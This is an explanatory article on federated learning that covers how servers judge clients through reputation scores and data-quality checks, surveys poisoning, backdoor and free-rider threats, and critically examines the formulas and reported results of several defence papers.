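# Checking client reputation and data quality in federated learning with possibly malicious participants

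## Federated learning and what the server can observe

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not pool. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals, companies or volunteers' computers. A central server sends each client a copy of the model, each client trains its copy on its own data, and the server combines the results into a better shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm. Google has since used federated learning to train next-word prediction for its Android keyboard, and Apple has used it to train speech recognition for Siri. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals have used it to train models on medical records, and banks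 have used it to train models on financial data to detect fraud.

The server's operator cannot inspect a client's data. Careless, lazy and hostile clients all send back the same kind of output, a long list of numbers, so the operator has to judge them indirectly. A reputation score rates an identified client on its past behaviour. A data-quality check tests repeatedly during training whether a client's contribution is good enough to use. Data provenance is a record or proof of where data came from and what happened to it. How much the operator can learn from any of these depends on what the server receives during training.

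### One round of training

A model's parameters are the numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the correct answers. Federated training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) splits a round into client selection, broadcast, local computation, aggregation and model update.

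A phone usually qualifies for selection only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so that training does not drain the battery or slow the phone down for its owner. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner et al., 2019) described Google's system for Android phones at the time, in which tens of thousands of devices might report that they were ready in one time window and the server picked a few hundred.

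The server then sends the selected clients the current model and a training program. Each client splits its data into small batches and, for each batch, shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With 600 examples, batches of 50 and five passes over the data, a client takes 60 steps, but it doesn't send the individual steps to the server. It subtracts the model it received from its final model and sends the difference, which is its update. The server averages only the updates that arrive in time and adds the average to the shared model. If too few clients report, it abandons the round.

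The averaging rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. Write $w_t$ for the shared model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the clients that take part, $n_k$ for the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $\Delta_k$ for its update. Then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\,\Delta_k$$

Clients with more data count for more. (McMahan and colleagues print the sum over all clients; when only some take part, the weights have to run over those, or they would not add up to one.)

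Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients take part:

| Client | Examples | Weight | Local result | Update | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | 2.4 | +0.4 | +0.24 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 2.1 | +0.1 | +0.03 |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The weighted updates add up to +0.17, so the new parameter is 2.17. Client C's update was large and negative, but it made little difference because C has few examples. The server knows that count only from C's own report. If C had claimed 1,000 examples, its weight would have been about 0.53 and the new parameter would have been 1.62, below the starting value of 2.

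### What reaches the server

In the plain version of the method, the server can record:

- each client's update, with one number for every parameter of the model;
- the size of the client's dataset, as the client states it;
- participation: which clients checked in, which ones it selected, which finished and which dropped out;
- timing and technical details. Bonawitz and colleagues logged how long training ran on a phone, how much memory it used, which errors occurred, and the phone model and software version, all without personal identifiers.

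The server cannot see the data, the labels (the correct answers attached to the training examples) or the training itself. Avent and colleagues note that it cannot directly detect even a software error that inverts the pixels of every image on a client. The server also has no way to check whether a client ran the training program at all, since any list of numbers of the right length has the form of an update.

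Hardware can close a little of this gap. Google's phone system used Android's remote attestation, in which a device proves it is a genuine phone running the genuine app. Bonawitz and colleagues wrote that this gives "some protection" against compromised devices, but acknowledged that it does not stop people from using genuine phones to steer a model.

Updates can also reveal private information about a client. For a simple model that counts words, the non-zero entries of an update can show which words the phone's owner typed. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) notes that a dishonest operator could mine single updates for such details. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to prevent this. Each pair of clients agrees on random masks that cancel when the server adds all the updates, so the server obtains the sum but no single update (*Federated Learning with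 Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation*, 2019). FedAvg still works because it needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of the dataset sizes (*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, 2016), but the server can no longer run checks that inspect individual updates.

Google's newest keyboard system further limits what the operator can see. Phones now upload the training data itself, in encrypted form. Only programs published in advance can decrypt it, and only inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed and let outsiders verify what code is running. The operator can tell which uploads go into a round but not what they contain. Daly and colleagues (2026) compare this with the older system, in which 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each reached 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices over 38 days. The new system trained on 17.8 million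 uploads after about six days of collection. Whether it still counts as federated learning depends on the definition. The definition in general use since 2019 required raw data to stay with the client; Daly and colleagues (2024) replaced that condition with one about the client's control over who may compute what. By itself, the new system changes little about judging clients, because encryption hides both true and false records from the operator.

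### Phones and institutions

How much one bad client matters depends heavily on the setting. Cross-device training uses phones or similar devices in very large numbers, which Avent and colleagues estimate at up to ten billion. Only a fraction are available at any moment, and 5% or more of those in a round can be expected to drop out. The server does not address them by name. Cross-silo training joins a few known organisations, typically between 2 and 100, such as hospitals or banks. They are nearly always available, and each has an identity that a score can be attached to. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that every client usually takes part in every round of cross-silo training.

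In the cross-device setting, an attacker who controls one phone among millions may achieve nothing. A malicious hospital among ten can have more influence, and it can adapt its behaviour from round to round. However, a hospital is easier to hold accountable than a nearly anonymous phone, because it has a known identity, contracts and a legal department.

### Honest clients that differ

In practice, client $i$ draws each example, an input $x$ with a label $y$, from its own distribution $P_i(x, y)$. When these distributions differ between clients, the data is non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and honest updates point in different directions. If each client's data were instead a random draw from one common pool, the data would be IID, honest updates would look roughly alike, and bad ones would be easy to spot.

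Avent and colleagues classify the differences between clients' data by what varies. The inputs may differ, as when people write the same words in different handwriting. Labels may occur in different proportions, as with kangaroos, which appear mainly in photographs from Australia or zoos. The same label may cover inputs that look different, such as parked cars with and without snow on them. Two clients may give the same input different labels because tastes and regional usage vary. Some clients also have far more data than others. Differing labels for the same input make attackers harder to identify, because a falsified label produces exactly that pattern.

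Few researchers have access to real fleets of phones or networks of hospitals, so most divide a public dataset among simulated clients. They usually do this with the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) splits the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset of small pictures, among 100 clients with 500 images each. It draws each client's class proportions $q$ from $\text{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall class mix and $\alpha$ sets the skew. As $\alpha$ grows very large, all clients have the same mix, and as it approaches zero, each client holds a single class. Although every client was honest, FedAvg's accuracy with five clients per round fell to around 35% on heavily skewed splits, compared with 86% for a model trained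 centrally on all the data.

The method is still standard. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) uses it with a parameter of 0.5 to imitate differing medical sites, and *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses 0.5 for what it calls severe heterogeneity. However, the same value can produce different splits because papers define the parameter differently. *Rethinking LoRA* draws from $\text{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}_K)$, which gives each of the $K$ classes a parameter of 0.5. Hsu and colleagues divide $\alpha$ among the classes, so with ten classes their 0.5 means 0.05 per class, which produces a far more uneven split.

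A more basic limit of the Dirichlet split is that it changes only how often each label occurs. Every image keeps its true label and original appearance, so each artificial client holds a skewed sample of one common pool. The split therefore doesn't simulate differences such as those between hospitals with different scanners or patient populations. Avent and colleagues expect real federated datasets to mix several kinds of difference, and they list describing real datasets as an open problem.

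### Where bad updates come from

Some bad updates are unintentional. A cheap camera may produce blurred images, or a user may mislabel an example by tapping the wrong button. Such faulty data is probably more common than attacks, though usually less damaging.

A free-rider wants the finished model without contributing to it. Avent and colleagues describe the worry among competing firms that a rival will contribute little and receive the same model as everyone else. The free-rider does not want to harm the model, but its update carries little or nothing learned from real data. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists free-riders alongside poisoning as a threat to model performance.

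Poisoning is deliberate corruption of the shared model, and it takes two forms. In data poisoning, someone alters the training examples or their labels, and the client then trains on them as instructed. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself and need not train at all. Model poisoning is at least as powerful, because the attacker can directly send any update that poisoned data would produce. Data poisoning requires less access, because the attacker only has to influence what data a client collects, not control its software. Avent and colleagues think many more clients may be vulnerable to data poisoning than to model poisoning.

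Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, while a targeted attack changes its behaviour only on a few chosen inputs. In a targeted attack called a backdoor, the model might label green cars as birds and perform normally on everything else. Khan and colleagues call targeted attacks much weaker because they affect only a subset of inputs. That is a fair measure of their reach, but an operator who watches overall accuracy will notice an untargeted attack and may well miss a targeted one. Avent and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with 10% of the devices planted a backdoor despite the server's anomaly detectors, using poisoned updates that looked and behaved much like ordinary ones.

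### Two hospitals

A group of hospitals might train a model that estimates the probability $p$ of bleeding from a brain scan. In the simplest such model, a scan with features $x$ and label $y$ (1 for bleeding, 0 for healthy) shifts the parameters in proportion to $(y - p)\,x$.

One hospital has unusual patients. The model was trained on few people like them, so it mistakes many of their healthy scans for bleeding and gives $p = 0.9$ where the correct label is 0. Another hospital has ordinary patients, and the model correctly gives $p = 0.9$ on a scan that shows bleeding, but someone has falsified the label to 0. In both cases $y - p$ is −0.9. Both hospitals report a high loss and send a large update that opposes the other clients' updates, as client C did in the table, although the first hospital's update helps correct the model and the second's corrupts it.

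In experiments with brain scans and other images, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *FedPCA* that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both had higher loss than the rest, and that their ranges overlapped. Methods that give high-loss clients more weight, in order to serve rare groups better, also gave more weight to the mislabelled clients. Adding a defence against wrong labels lowered the weight of both groups. The rare data was simulated by adding random noise to ordinary images, so the size of the overlap among real hospitals is unknown. Wu and colleagues could separate the two groups by also measuring how well the model distinguishes a client's inputs without using the labels, but each client computes that figure itself and reports it to the server.

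A server that rejects anything unusual will reject both hospitals. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that standard defences can reject honest clients with statistically rare data, and that minority groups are particularly at risk. The first hospital then becomes a false positive, an honest client that the check treats as malicious, and the finished model continues to misread its patients' scans.

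## What a reputation score measures

In any single round, a hospital with unusual patients and a hospital with falsified labels look alike to the server. A reputation score uses an identified client's record from earlier rounds to predict how likely that client's next contribution is to be good.

Reputation scores are older than federated learning. Jøsang and Ismail wrote *The Beta Reputation System* (2002) for auction sites such as eBay, where strangers trade and can rarely enforce a contract in court. They treated a trader's rating as an indication of how the trader would behave in future transactions. *A Survey on Participant Selection for Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (Soltani, Haghighi and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to clients and defines reputation as a measure of trustworthiness based on past interactions.

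A reputation score can predict a client's behavior only if the client keeps the same identity. Jøsang and Ismail noted that traders could erase bad feedback by changing their names. The prediction also needs a rule that marks each past round as good or bad. These rules differ widely between methods, and a score can only predict whether the client will pass the same rule again.

A client's history is most useful for handling one-off accidents. An honest client that sends one odd update after a software fault can recover its reputation over the following rounds. But a hospital with unusual patients sends odd updates in every round, so a longer record may only make the server more confident in a wrong judgement.

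### Anomaly, contribution and trust

An anomaly score describes one update in one round, usually by its distance from the other updates. It can be computed without knowing which client sent the update or what that client sent before. Many reputation systems use anomaly scores as inputs, but a client with a good reputation can still have a high anomaly score in the current round.

Contribution is how much a client has helped the model. A clinic with 50 flawless scans may deserve an excellent reputation even though it has contributed very little. A large hospital may have contributed more than any other client and still be untrustworthy in the next round if an attacker has since taken over its server.

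*MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025), a scheme for paying clients, measures contribution and reliability separately. A client's contribution is the part of its update that points the same way as the overall update, with a penalty for poor alignment. To measure reliability, the server checks whether the client's response time fits the computing power it claims and whether it added the agreed amount of privacy noise. The payment combines contribution, speed and reliability. Reliability still depends partly on contribution, because the server cannot see the noise directly and looks for outliers among the contribution figures instead.

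Trust is the decision to rely on someone. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, illustrates this with an old rope. A person who thinks the rope might break will refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but use it to escape a real fire. The person considers the rope equally reliable both times but decides differently. Trust can also go against reputation when someone has private knowledge. For example, the operator of a hospital consortium might keep a low-scoring hospital after inspecting its scanners and finding nothing wrong.

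In federated learning, a threshold on the score usually determines whether a client is kept or removed. Madabushi and colleagues simulated 100 clients with skewed shares of an income dataset, ten of which misreported. With a threshold of 0.10, an average of 1.4 misreporting clients remained and no honest clients were removed. A threshold of 0.30 removed every misreporting client, along with ten honest ones. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful it would be to keep a misreporting client or lose an honest one, which the reputation score does not measure.

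### Counting good and bad outcomes

The simplest reputation system counts. Suppose a client has had $r$ good rounds and $s$ bad ones, and has some unknown probability $p$ of a good round. Before any evidence, the beta reputation system treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After the evidence, a beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $s+1$ describes which values are plausible, and its mean is the score:

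$$\text{score} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

In Jøsang and Ismail's example, a record of seven good outcomes and one bad gives a score of 0.8, because the formula adds one to the number of good outcomes and two to the total, making 8/10. A newcomer with no record gets 0.5. A client with ten good rounds and ten bad ones also gets 0.5, although the server knows a lot about that client and nothing about the newcomer.

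Subjective logic keeps the difference visible. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, set out this system for reasoning with incomplete evidence. It replaces the single number with an opinion made up of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. The counts translate directly:

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The opinion about the newcomer has 0 belief, 0 disbelief and 1 uncertainty. The opinion about the client with the mixed record has about 0.45 belief, 0.45 disbelief and 0.09 uncertainty. Belief plus half the uncertainty equals the beta score.

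Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, brought subjective logic to federated learning but changed the meaning of uncertainty. In their version $u$ is the probability that a data packet gets lost between client and server. Belief is $(1-u)$ times the share of good rounds, and the score is $b + \gamma u$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the two versions compare as follows:

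| Record | Packet loss | $u$ from evidence | Score | $u$ from packet loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 0 bad | 0% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 7 good, 1 bad | 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 70 good, 10 bad | 20% | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With the second version, a client earns a perfect score after one good round over a perfect connection, and eighty rounds of evidence don't change the uncertainty. Kang and colleagues partly correct for this with a "multi-weight" version, which raises the opinion of clients that have worked with the server more often than average, counts recent rounds more heavily, and gives good and bad outcomes different weights. It also includes opinions, stored on a shared blockchain, from other organisations that have used the same client. The survey *Blockchain-empowered Federated Learning* (2024) found this a popular way to compute reputation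 in blockchain-based systems.

Kang and colleagues count a round as good if the client's update passes a separate test for poisoning and its computing time fits the amount of data it claims to have. Any other round counts as bad, whether the cause is an attack, laziness or poor data. Their simulation had ten clients, including two attackers and four "unreliable" clients. The unreliable clients had correct labels, but each held only some of the ten classes of handwritten digits. The experiment measured data quality by how closely a client's mix of classes matched the whole population's, so a hospital with unusual patients would by definition be a bad client. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their main poisoning test assumes fairly uniform data, and they list better tests for non-IID data as future work.

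Plain counting also gives a round from last year the same weight as one from today, so Jøsang and Ismail added a forgetting factor. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a system with no central server, where participants assess each other. After every round, the system multiplies both parameters by 0.95 and adds 1 to the one that matches the outcome. The score then depends on the order of the outcomes. For example, seven good rounds followed by a bad one give 0.79, while a bad round followed by seven good ones gives 0.83.

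Forgetting also limits how much evidence a client can accumulate, because the two parameters can never add up to more than 20. Jia and colleagues define uncertainty as one divided by this sum, so it starts at 0.5 for a newcomer and cannot fall below 0.05. Clients whose uncertainty is above 0.1 may not take part in the most sensitive operations, even if their score is high. With the printed formula, a newcomer needs twelve rounds to get below this limit.

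In this system, an update has a good outcome when at least three evaluators test it and most find that it improves accuracy on a public set of test images. Jia and colleagues show that the expected gap between the reputation scores of honest and malicious participants converges to the difference between their pass rates, if those rates stay constant. An honest participant whose updates pass 70% of the time therefore ends up with a score near 0.7. The 30% of failures may come from unusual data, noisy evaluation or real mistakes, and the score does not distinguish between these causes.

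### Averaging recent rounds

Many systems average a quality score instead of keeping counts. In a moving average with memory $\beta$, the new reputation is $\beta$ times the old one plus $(1-\beta)$ times the latest score. The two approaches are closely related. Once the parameters in Jia and colleagues' system add up to 20, each further round amounts to a moving average with $\beta = 0.95$. A pure moving average doesn't track how much evidence supports a score, so a score of 0.5 might belong to a newcomer or to a veteran.

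*VARS-FL* (2026), a method for choosing clients among connected devices, averages a client's last five quality scores, because a single round's score is noisy, and multiplies the average by $\log(1+p)$, where $p$ is the number of rounds the client has taken part in. A client with an average quality of 0.9 after two rounds gets 0.99, so it ranks below a client with an average of 0.5 after ten rounds, which gets 1.20. The server picks the top-ranked clients, which raises their participation counts further, and fills the remaining places at random to give others a chance. The resulting score partly measures how often a client has taken part, and it no longer predicts how good the client's next update will be.

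### Agreement with the majority

All of these formulas need a way to judge each round. The server could use test images, but it may not have suitable ones. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) proposes a "data-free" reputation for training that anyone can join, on the principle that "trust is not measured by performance, but by agreement with robust consensus".

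Their server first smooths each update by averaging it with its nearest neighbours. A filter called Multi-Krum then keeps a fixed number of the updates closest to the others. Each client scores 1 if the filter kept its update and 0 otherwise. To make this score less all-or-nothing, the server also measures how far the client is from the rest, relative to the typical deviation, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A weighted mix of the two numbers enters a moving average, which starts with 95% of the weight on the past and shifts towards recent rounds. When a training task ends, the server uses the result to update a longer-term reputation, which changes faster after bad results than after good ones.

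The score therefore estimates how often the filter will accept a client. Honest clients fail regularly, partly because the filter kept only 13 of 20 updates in the main experiments. With no attackers present, plain Multi-Krum so rejected seven of the 20 honest clients, or 35%, while Bouchiha and Blanc's modified filter rejected 19%. With six attackers planting a backdoor, the modified filter caught about 96% or more of them and rejected between 22% and 26% of honest clients in most settings.

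Bouchiha and Blanc report that honest clients end with reputations around 0.8 and attackers below 0.1. They simulated these reputations by drawing each client's acceptances at random, using average detection rates from the training runs, rather than tracking each client's reputation during the runs themselves. Every honest client had the same chance of rejection. The reputations therefore match the detection rates by construction.

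Assuming that every honest client has the same chance of rejection also hides the effect on clients with unusual data. With 14 honest clients and a false positive rate of 25%, each client might fail one round in four and keep a respectable score. But the average would be roughly the same if three or four hospitals with unusual patients failed every round and the other honest clients always passed. Those hospitals would then have reputation scores as low as an attacker's.

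The filter's failures also affect reputation scores. DeepSight, one of the older defences in the comparison, detected none of the attackers. In the simulation that used its detection rates, attackers finished with a reputation of about 0.76.

### FLARE's three scores

Most recent systems combine several of these ingredients. One of the most detailed examples is *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025), in which the server computes three scores for each client that takes part in a round.

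To compute the consistency score, the server measures the cosine similarity between a client's new update and a moving average of its earlier ones. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The server then updates a moving average, with 70% of the weight on the old value. A client loses points if its updates suddenly change direction, but one that has had falsified labels since the first round does not change direction, so it can score as well as an honest client. When Younesi and colleagues explain their results, they describe this score as a measure of how an update affects the model's performance, but the formula includes no such measure.

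The anomaly score compares a client's update with the others in the same round. The server computes the distance $d$ between the update and the average update, after dividing each parameter's deviation by its usual spread. The score is 1 up to a distance of 2.5 and then falls as $e^{-0.5(d-2.5)}$. As written, this formula cannot work for a large model, because the distance grows with the number of parameters. In the largest model tested, which has 11.2 million parameters, an ordinary update would have a distance of around 3,300 and a score of almost zero. A working version has to rescale the distance.

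The third score, for participation, gives 70% of the weight to the share of recent rounds the client joined and 30% to how steady its response times are. Younesi and colleagues intend it to catch free-riders, which they describe as clients that rarely participate. However, a free-rider that promptly returns worthless updates in every round would get full marks, and an honest client on a phone with a poor connection would score lower.

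A client's reputation, $R$, is a weighted sum of the three scores, with weights that change from round to round. A score gets more weight if it varies widely between clients and if it separates clients with good records from those with bad ones. The server also gives more weight to the anomaly score early in training, when honest updates still vary a lot, and to the other two later on. If it identifies a type of attack in recent rounds, it increases the weight of the score that suits that attack.

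The threshold moves as well:

$$\Theta = 0.5 + 0.4 \times \text{convergence} - 0.5 \times \text{share of suspicious clients}$$

The server raises its threshold as the model converges and lowers it when many clients look suspicious, so that it does not exclude too many at once. A large attack therefore lowers the threshold, by 0.15 if 30% of clients look suspicious.

A client whose reputation score $R$ is at or above $\Theta$ is trusted, and its update counts in full. Between $\Theta/2$ and $\Theta$ the client is suspicious and its update counts with weight $R/\Theta$. Below $\Theta/2$ the server leaves the update out. Partial weighting is sensible for the two hospitals, because the server does not know which one is honest and can give both updates partial weight. However, this also lets in part of the poisoned update.

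### Where the gains and losses go

After each round, FLARE adds 0.05 to the reputation of a client that behaved well and subtracts 0.15 from one that behaved suspiciously. One bad round should therefore cost as much as three good rounds earn. The full procedure, which the paper prints as Algorithm 2, does not quite achieve this. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and three clients with equally large datasets take part:

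| Client | Combined score | Category | Weight by category | Weight in Algorithm 2 | Stored afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.80 | trusted | 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| E | 0.45 | suspicious | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.20 | untrusted | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The paper's description and its algorithm use different weights. The algorithm multiplies each update by the client's reputation, so even trusted clients get unequal weights. It also adds 0.05 to the reputation of every client above $\Theta/2$, so client E gains reputation in a round when the server found it suspicious.

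The larger problem is that if the server selects client E again in the next round, it recomputes E's combined score from the three components and overwrites the stored 0.50. This erases the gain of 0.05, and it would also erase a loss of 0.15. The consistency and participation scores still reflect some of the client's history, but the rule that trust is slow to build and quick to lose has no effect on how much weight the client gets.

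The stored value does matter for clients that sit out. The algorithm applies gains and losses to all clients, and in the experiments only 10 of 100 took part in each round. If the threshold stays at 0.6, client E's stored reputation rises from 0.45 to 1.0 in eleven steps even if the server never selects it again. Client F drops to zero after one more round and stays there, because only clients above half the threshold gain reputation. F could recover only by taking part and earning a new combined score, but Younesi and colleagues drew participants at random from clients that met the reputation threshold, so F would never be selected. They present FLARE as giving temporarily unreliable clients a way to redeem themselves, but the printed algorithm prevents this.

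When Younesi and colleagues removed the gains and losses, accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points on average, so the rule had an effect in their software. It may have affected which clients were selected, or the software may combine the two scores differently from the printed rule. Raising or lowering the stored reputation according to each new combined score would match the description.

### FLARE's results

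Younesi and colleagues simulated 100 clients over 200 rounds on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and CIFAR-10. They ran each configuration five times. With 10 clients per round, each client took part about 20 times on average in each run, so its reputation rests on a short record.

Younesi and colleagues tested six attacks. Four are fairly crude: falsified labels, random noise, oversized updates, and an "adaptive" attacker that behaves honestly 70% of the time. The other two imitate honest clients. ALIE ("A Little Is Enough") produces harmful updates that stay within the normal spread of honest ones. Statistical Mimicry, which they designed, mixes honest updates with a small, steady drift.

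The paper presents the following F1 scores as detection quality after 200 rounds, on non-IID data:

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.958 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| Falsified labels | 0.929 | 0.891 | 0.790 |
| Random noise | 0.939 | 0.885 | 0.784 |
| Oversized updates | 0.928 | 0.886 | 0.771 |
| Adaptive | 0.916 | 0.889 | 0.787 |
| ALIE | 0.863 | 0.226 | 0.293 |
| Statistical Mimicry | 0.826 | 0.511 | 0.710 |
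| All combined | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.681 |

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged clients that really are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious clients that the server flags. If $TP$ is the number of attackers caught, $FP$ the number of honest clients flagged and $FN$ the number of attackers missed, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The F1 of 0.855 in the first row of the table is impossible under this definition. Without attackers, $TP$ and $FN$ are both zero, so F1 is zero if the server flags anyone and undefined if it flags no one.

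One of two ways to make sense of the F1 score of 0.855 on CIFAR-10 is to read it as a measure of how well the server recognises honest clients. With no attack, every client is honest, so precision would be perfect and the score would mean that the server wrongly rejected about one in four clients.

The table more likely shows how well the finished model classifies images. Its three scores for ALIE have the same digits as the model's accuracy under that attack in another of the paper's tables (86.3% on MNIST, 22.6% on SVHN and 29.3% on CIFAR-10). The scores for Statistical Mimicry match almost as closely. The scores for the other attacks do not match, although those experiments may have used different data splits. A figure comparing FLARE's detection on MNIST with that of seven other methods may have the same problem. It shows FLARE ahead by roughly 15–30% in F1, but one of the seven is plain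 FedAvg, which never flags a client.

The clearest detection figure, given in a footnote, is an F1 of 0.92 for identifying malicious clients over 20 training rounds. It comes from the settings that Younesi and colleagues picked as the best, so it is probably somewhat optimistic.

FLARE failed against ALIE on the two harder datasets, whether the table's numbers measure detection or classification. If they measure detection, FLARE missed most attackers or flagged many honest clients, and if they measure classification, the attack ruined the model. The loss suggests they measure classification. Younesi and colleagues write that the loss stayed near 1.49 on CIFAR-10 in all cases, but their table gives 3.85 under ALIE, which is worse than the 2.30 a model would get by assigning all ten classes equal probability.

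FLARE did much better against crude attacks. With random noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 92.2% to 85.1% as the share of attackers rose from 5% to 30%. When parts of the system were removed one at a time, accuracy dropped by an average of 8.4 points without partial weighting, 5.6 without the anomaly score, 4.2 without the consistency score and 2.8 without the participation score. The anomaly score, which does not use earlier rounds, therefore contributed more than either the consistency score or the participation score, which both track a client's history.

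### Hybrid Reputation Aggregation

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) describes a simpler system that scores a client's current update separately from its past record. The server computes the geometric median of the updates, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A client close to this point gets a score of 1 for the round, a distant one gets 0, and those in between get a fraction. The client's reputation is a moving average of these scores, so it carries over from round to round, unlike in FLARE's printed algorithm. The server then weights each update by the client's reputation multiplied by its current score, so a client needs both a good record and an update near the median to get a high weight.

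Sheikhi and colleagues tested it with ten clients that learned to recognise attacks in 5G network traffic. With 70% of the clients malicious, the full system reached 98.66% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 84.77% with only the current round's score and to 78.52% with only the reputation. In this test, a client's history was the weaker signal by itself, but adding it to the current score raised accuracy by almost 14 percentage points.

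The size of the effect probably depends on how the simulated attackers behave. A geometric median is a reliable reference point while most clients are honest. If seven clients out of ten are malicious and send nearly the same update, the median will lie among their updates, and the three honest clients will look like outliers. The defence can work against such a majority only if the attackers' updates are scattered.

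Six of the nine p-values in Sheikhi and colleagues' table are above the usual limit of 0.05, and one is as high as 0.73, although they write that every comparison with another method was statistically significant. In their test of the thresholds, accuracy fell from 98.66% to 72.60% when they raised the distance at which a client's weight reaches zero from 7 to 20. A higher limit in their formula admits more distant updates, so accuracy fell because the defence had become too lenient, not because it was too strict towards honest clients, as they concluded.

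## Why reputation is hard to define for simulated clients

Most of the experiments described so far gave reputation scores to simulated clients. A simulated client is part of a program. It trains on its share of a public dataset whenever the program selects it, then passes its update to a simulated server, often on the same machine. A score for such a client is easy to compute, but it is hard to say what the score refers to, because the client exists only during the experiment.

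A hospital's reputation can predict the hospital's conduct only if four conditions hold:

- The hospital keeps one identity, so its record stays attached to it.
- It takes part often enough to build up a record.
- Its conduct has causes outside the training process, such as an ageing scanner, a careless contractor or a hacked computer, and these causes last from one round to the next.
- Someone can find out whether the hospital was honest without relying on the score.

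In a simulation, the researcher assumes all four. Client 17 keeps its identity because the program numbers its clients. It returns because the program selects it again, and it misbehaves because the researcher programmed it to. The researcher also knows which clients misbehave. A good result therefore shows that the scoring rule can recover the researcher's choices. Whether the rule would work on hospitals or phones depends on how closely those choices resemble real behaviour, which the simulation cannot test.

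### Clients cut from one dataset

*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) points out that methods like the Dirichlet split assume all clients generate their data by the same random process, which may not be true of dissimilar users. Wang, Charles and colleagues recommend artificial splits for studying how an algorithm responds to more or less skew, but warn that the split data may not resemble real federated data.

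How the researcher divides the dataset can determine how well a check appears to work. When Madabushi and colleagues gave their clients IID data, every threshold they tried removed all the misreporting clients and no honest ones. With skewed data, as described above, their strictest threshold also removed ten honest clients. The honest clients behaved the same way in both cases but looked less alike when the data was skewed.

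Two ways of making data non-IID can also lead to different conclusions about the same defence. Khan and colleagues compared the Dirichlet split with another popular method, the Fang split, which sorts clients into one group per class and gives each group extra examples of its class. Clients within a group then hold very similar data. They tested the trimmed mean, a defence that discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, accuracy without an attack was 84% with the most uneven Fang split and 86% with the most uneven Dirichlet split. Under the same attack, it fell to 75% with the Fang split and 59% with the Dirichlet split. Honest updates were more scattered with the Dirichlet split, so poisoned updates were harder to distinguish from them.

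Khan and colleagues also surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning. About half used IID data. Only 20% used FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits grouped by writer, so each client corresponds to a real person.

The difference matters for defences that use a client's history. One of these is FLDetector, in which the server predicts each client's next update from its previous one:

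$$\hat g_t^{\,k} = g_{t-1}^{\,k} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_{t-1}^{\,k}$ is client $k$'s previous update, $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the change in the shared model since then, and $H_t$ is an estimate of how updates change as the model changes. The server measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual updates and averages it over recent rounds. If the clients fall into two clear groups, the server treats the group with the larger average distance as malicious.

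Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector after adding small distortions to the images or the labels. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where 20 of 100 clients were malicious, it found every attacker and raised no false alarms. On FEMNIST, where 60 of 300 clients were malicious, it flagged no clients. These results held for both kinds of distortion and both training algorithms they tried.

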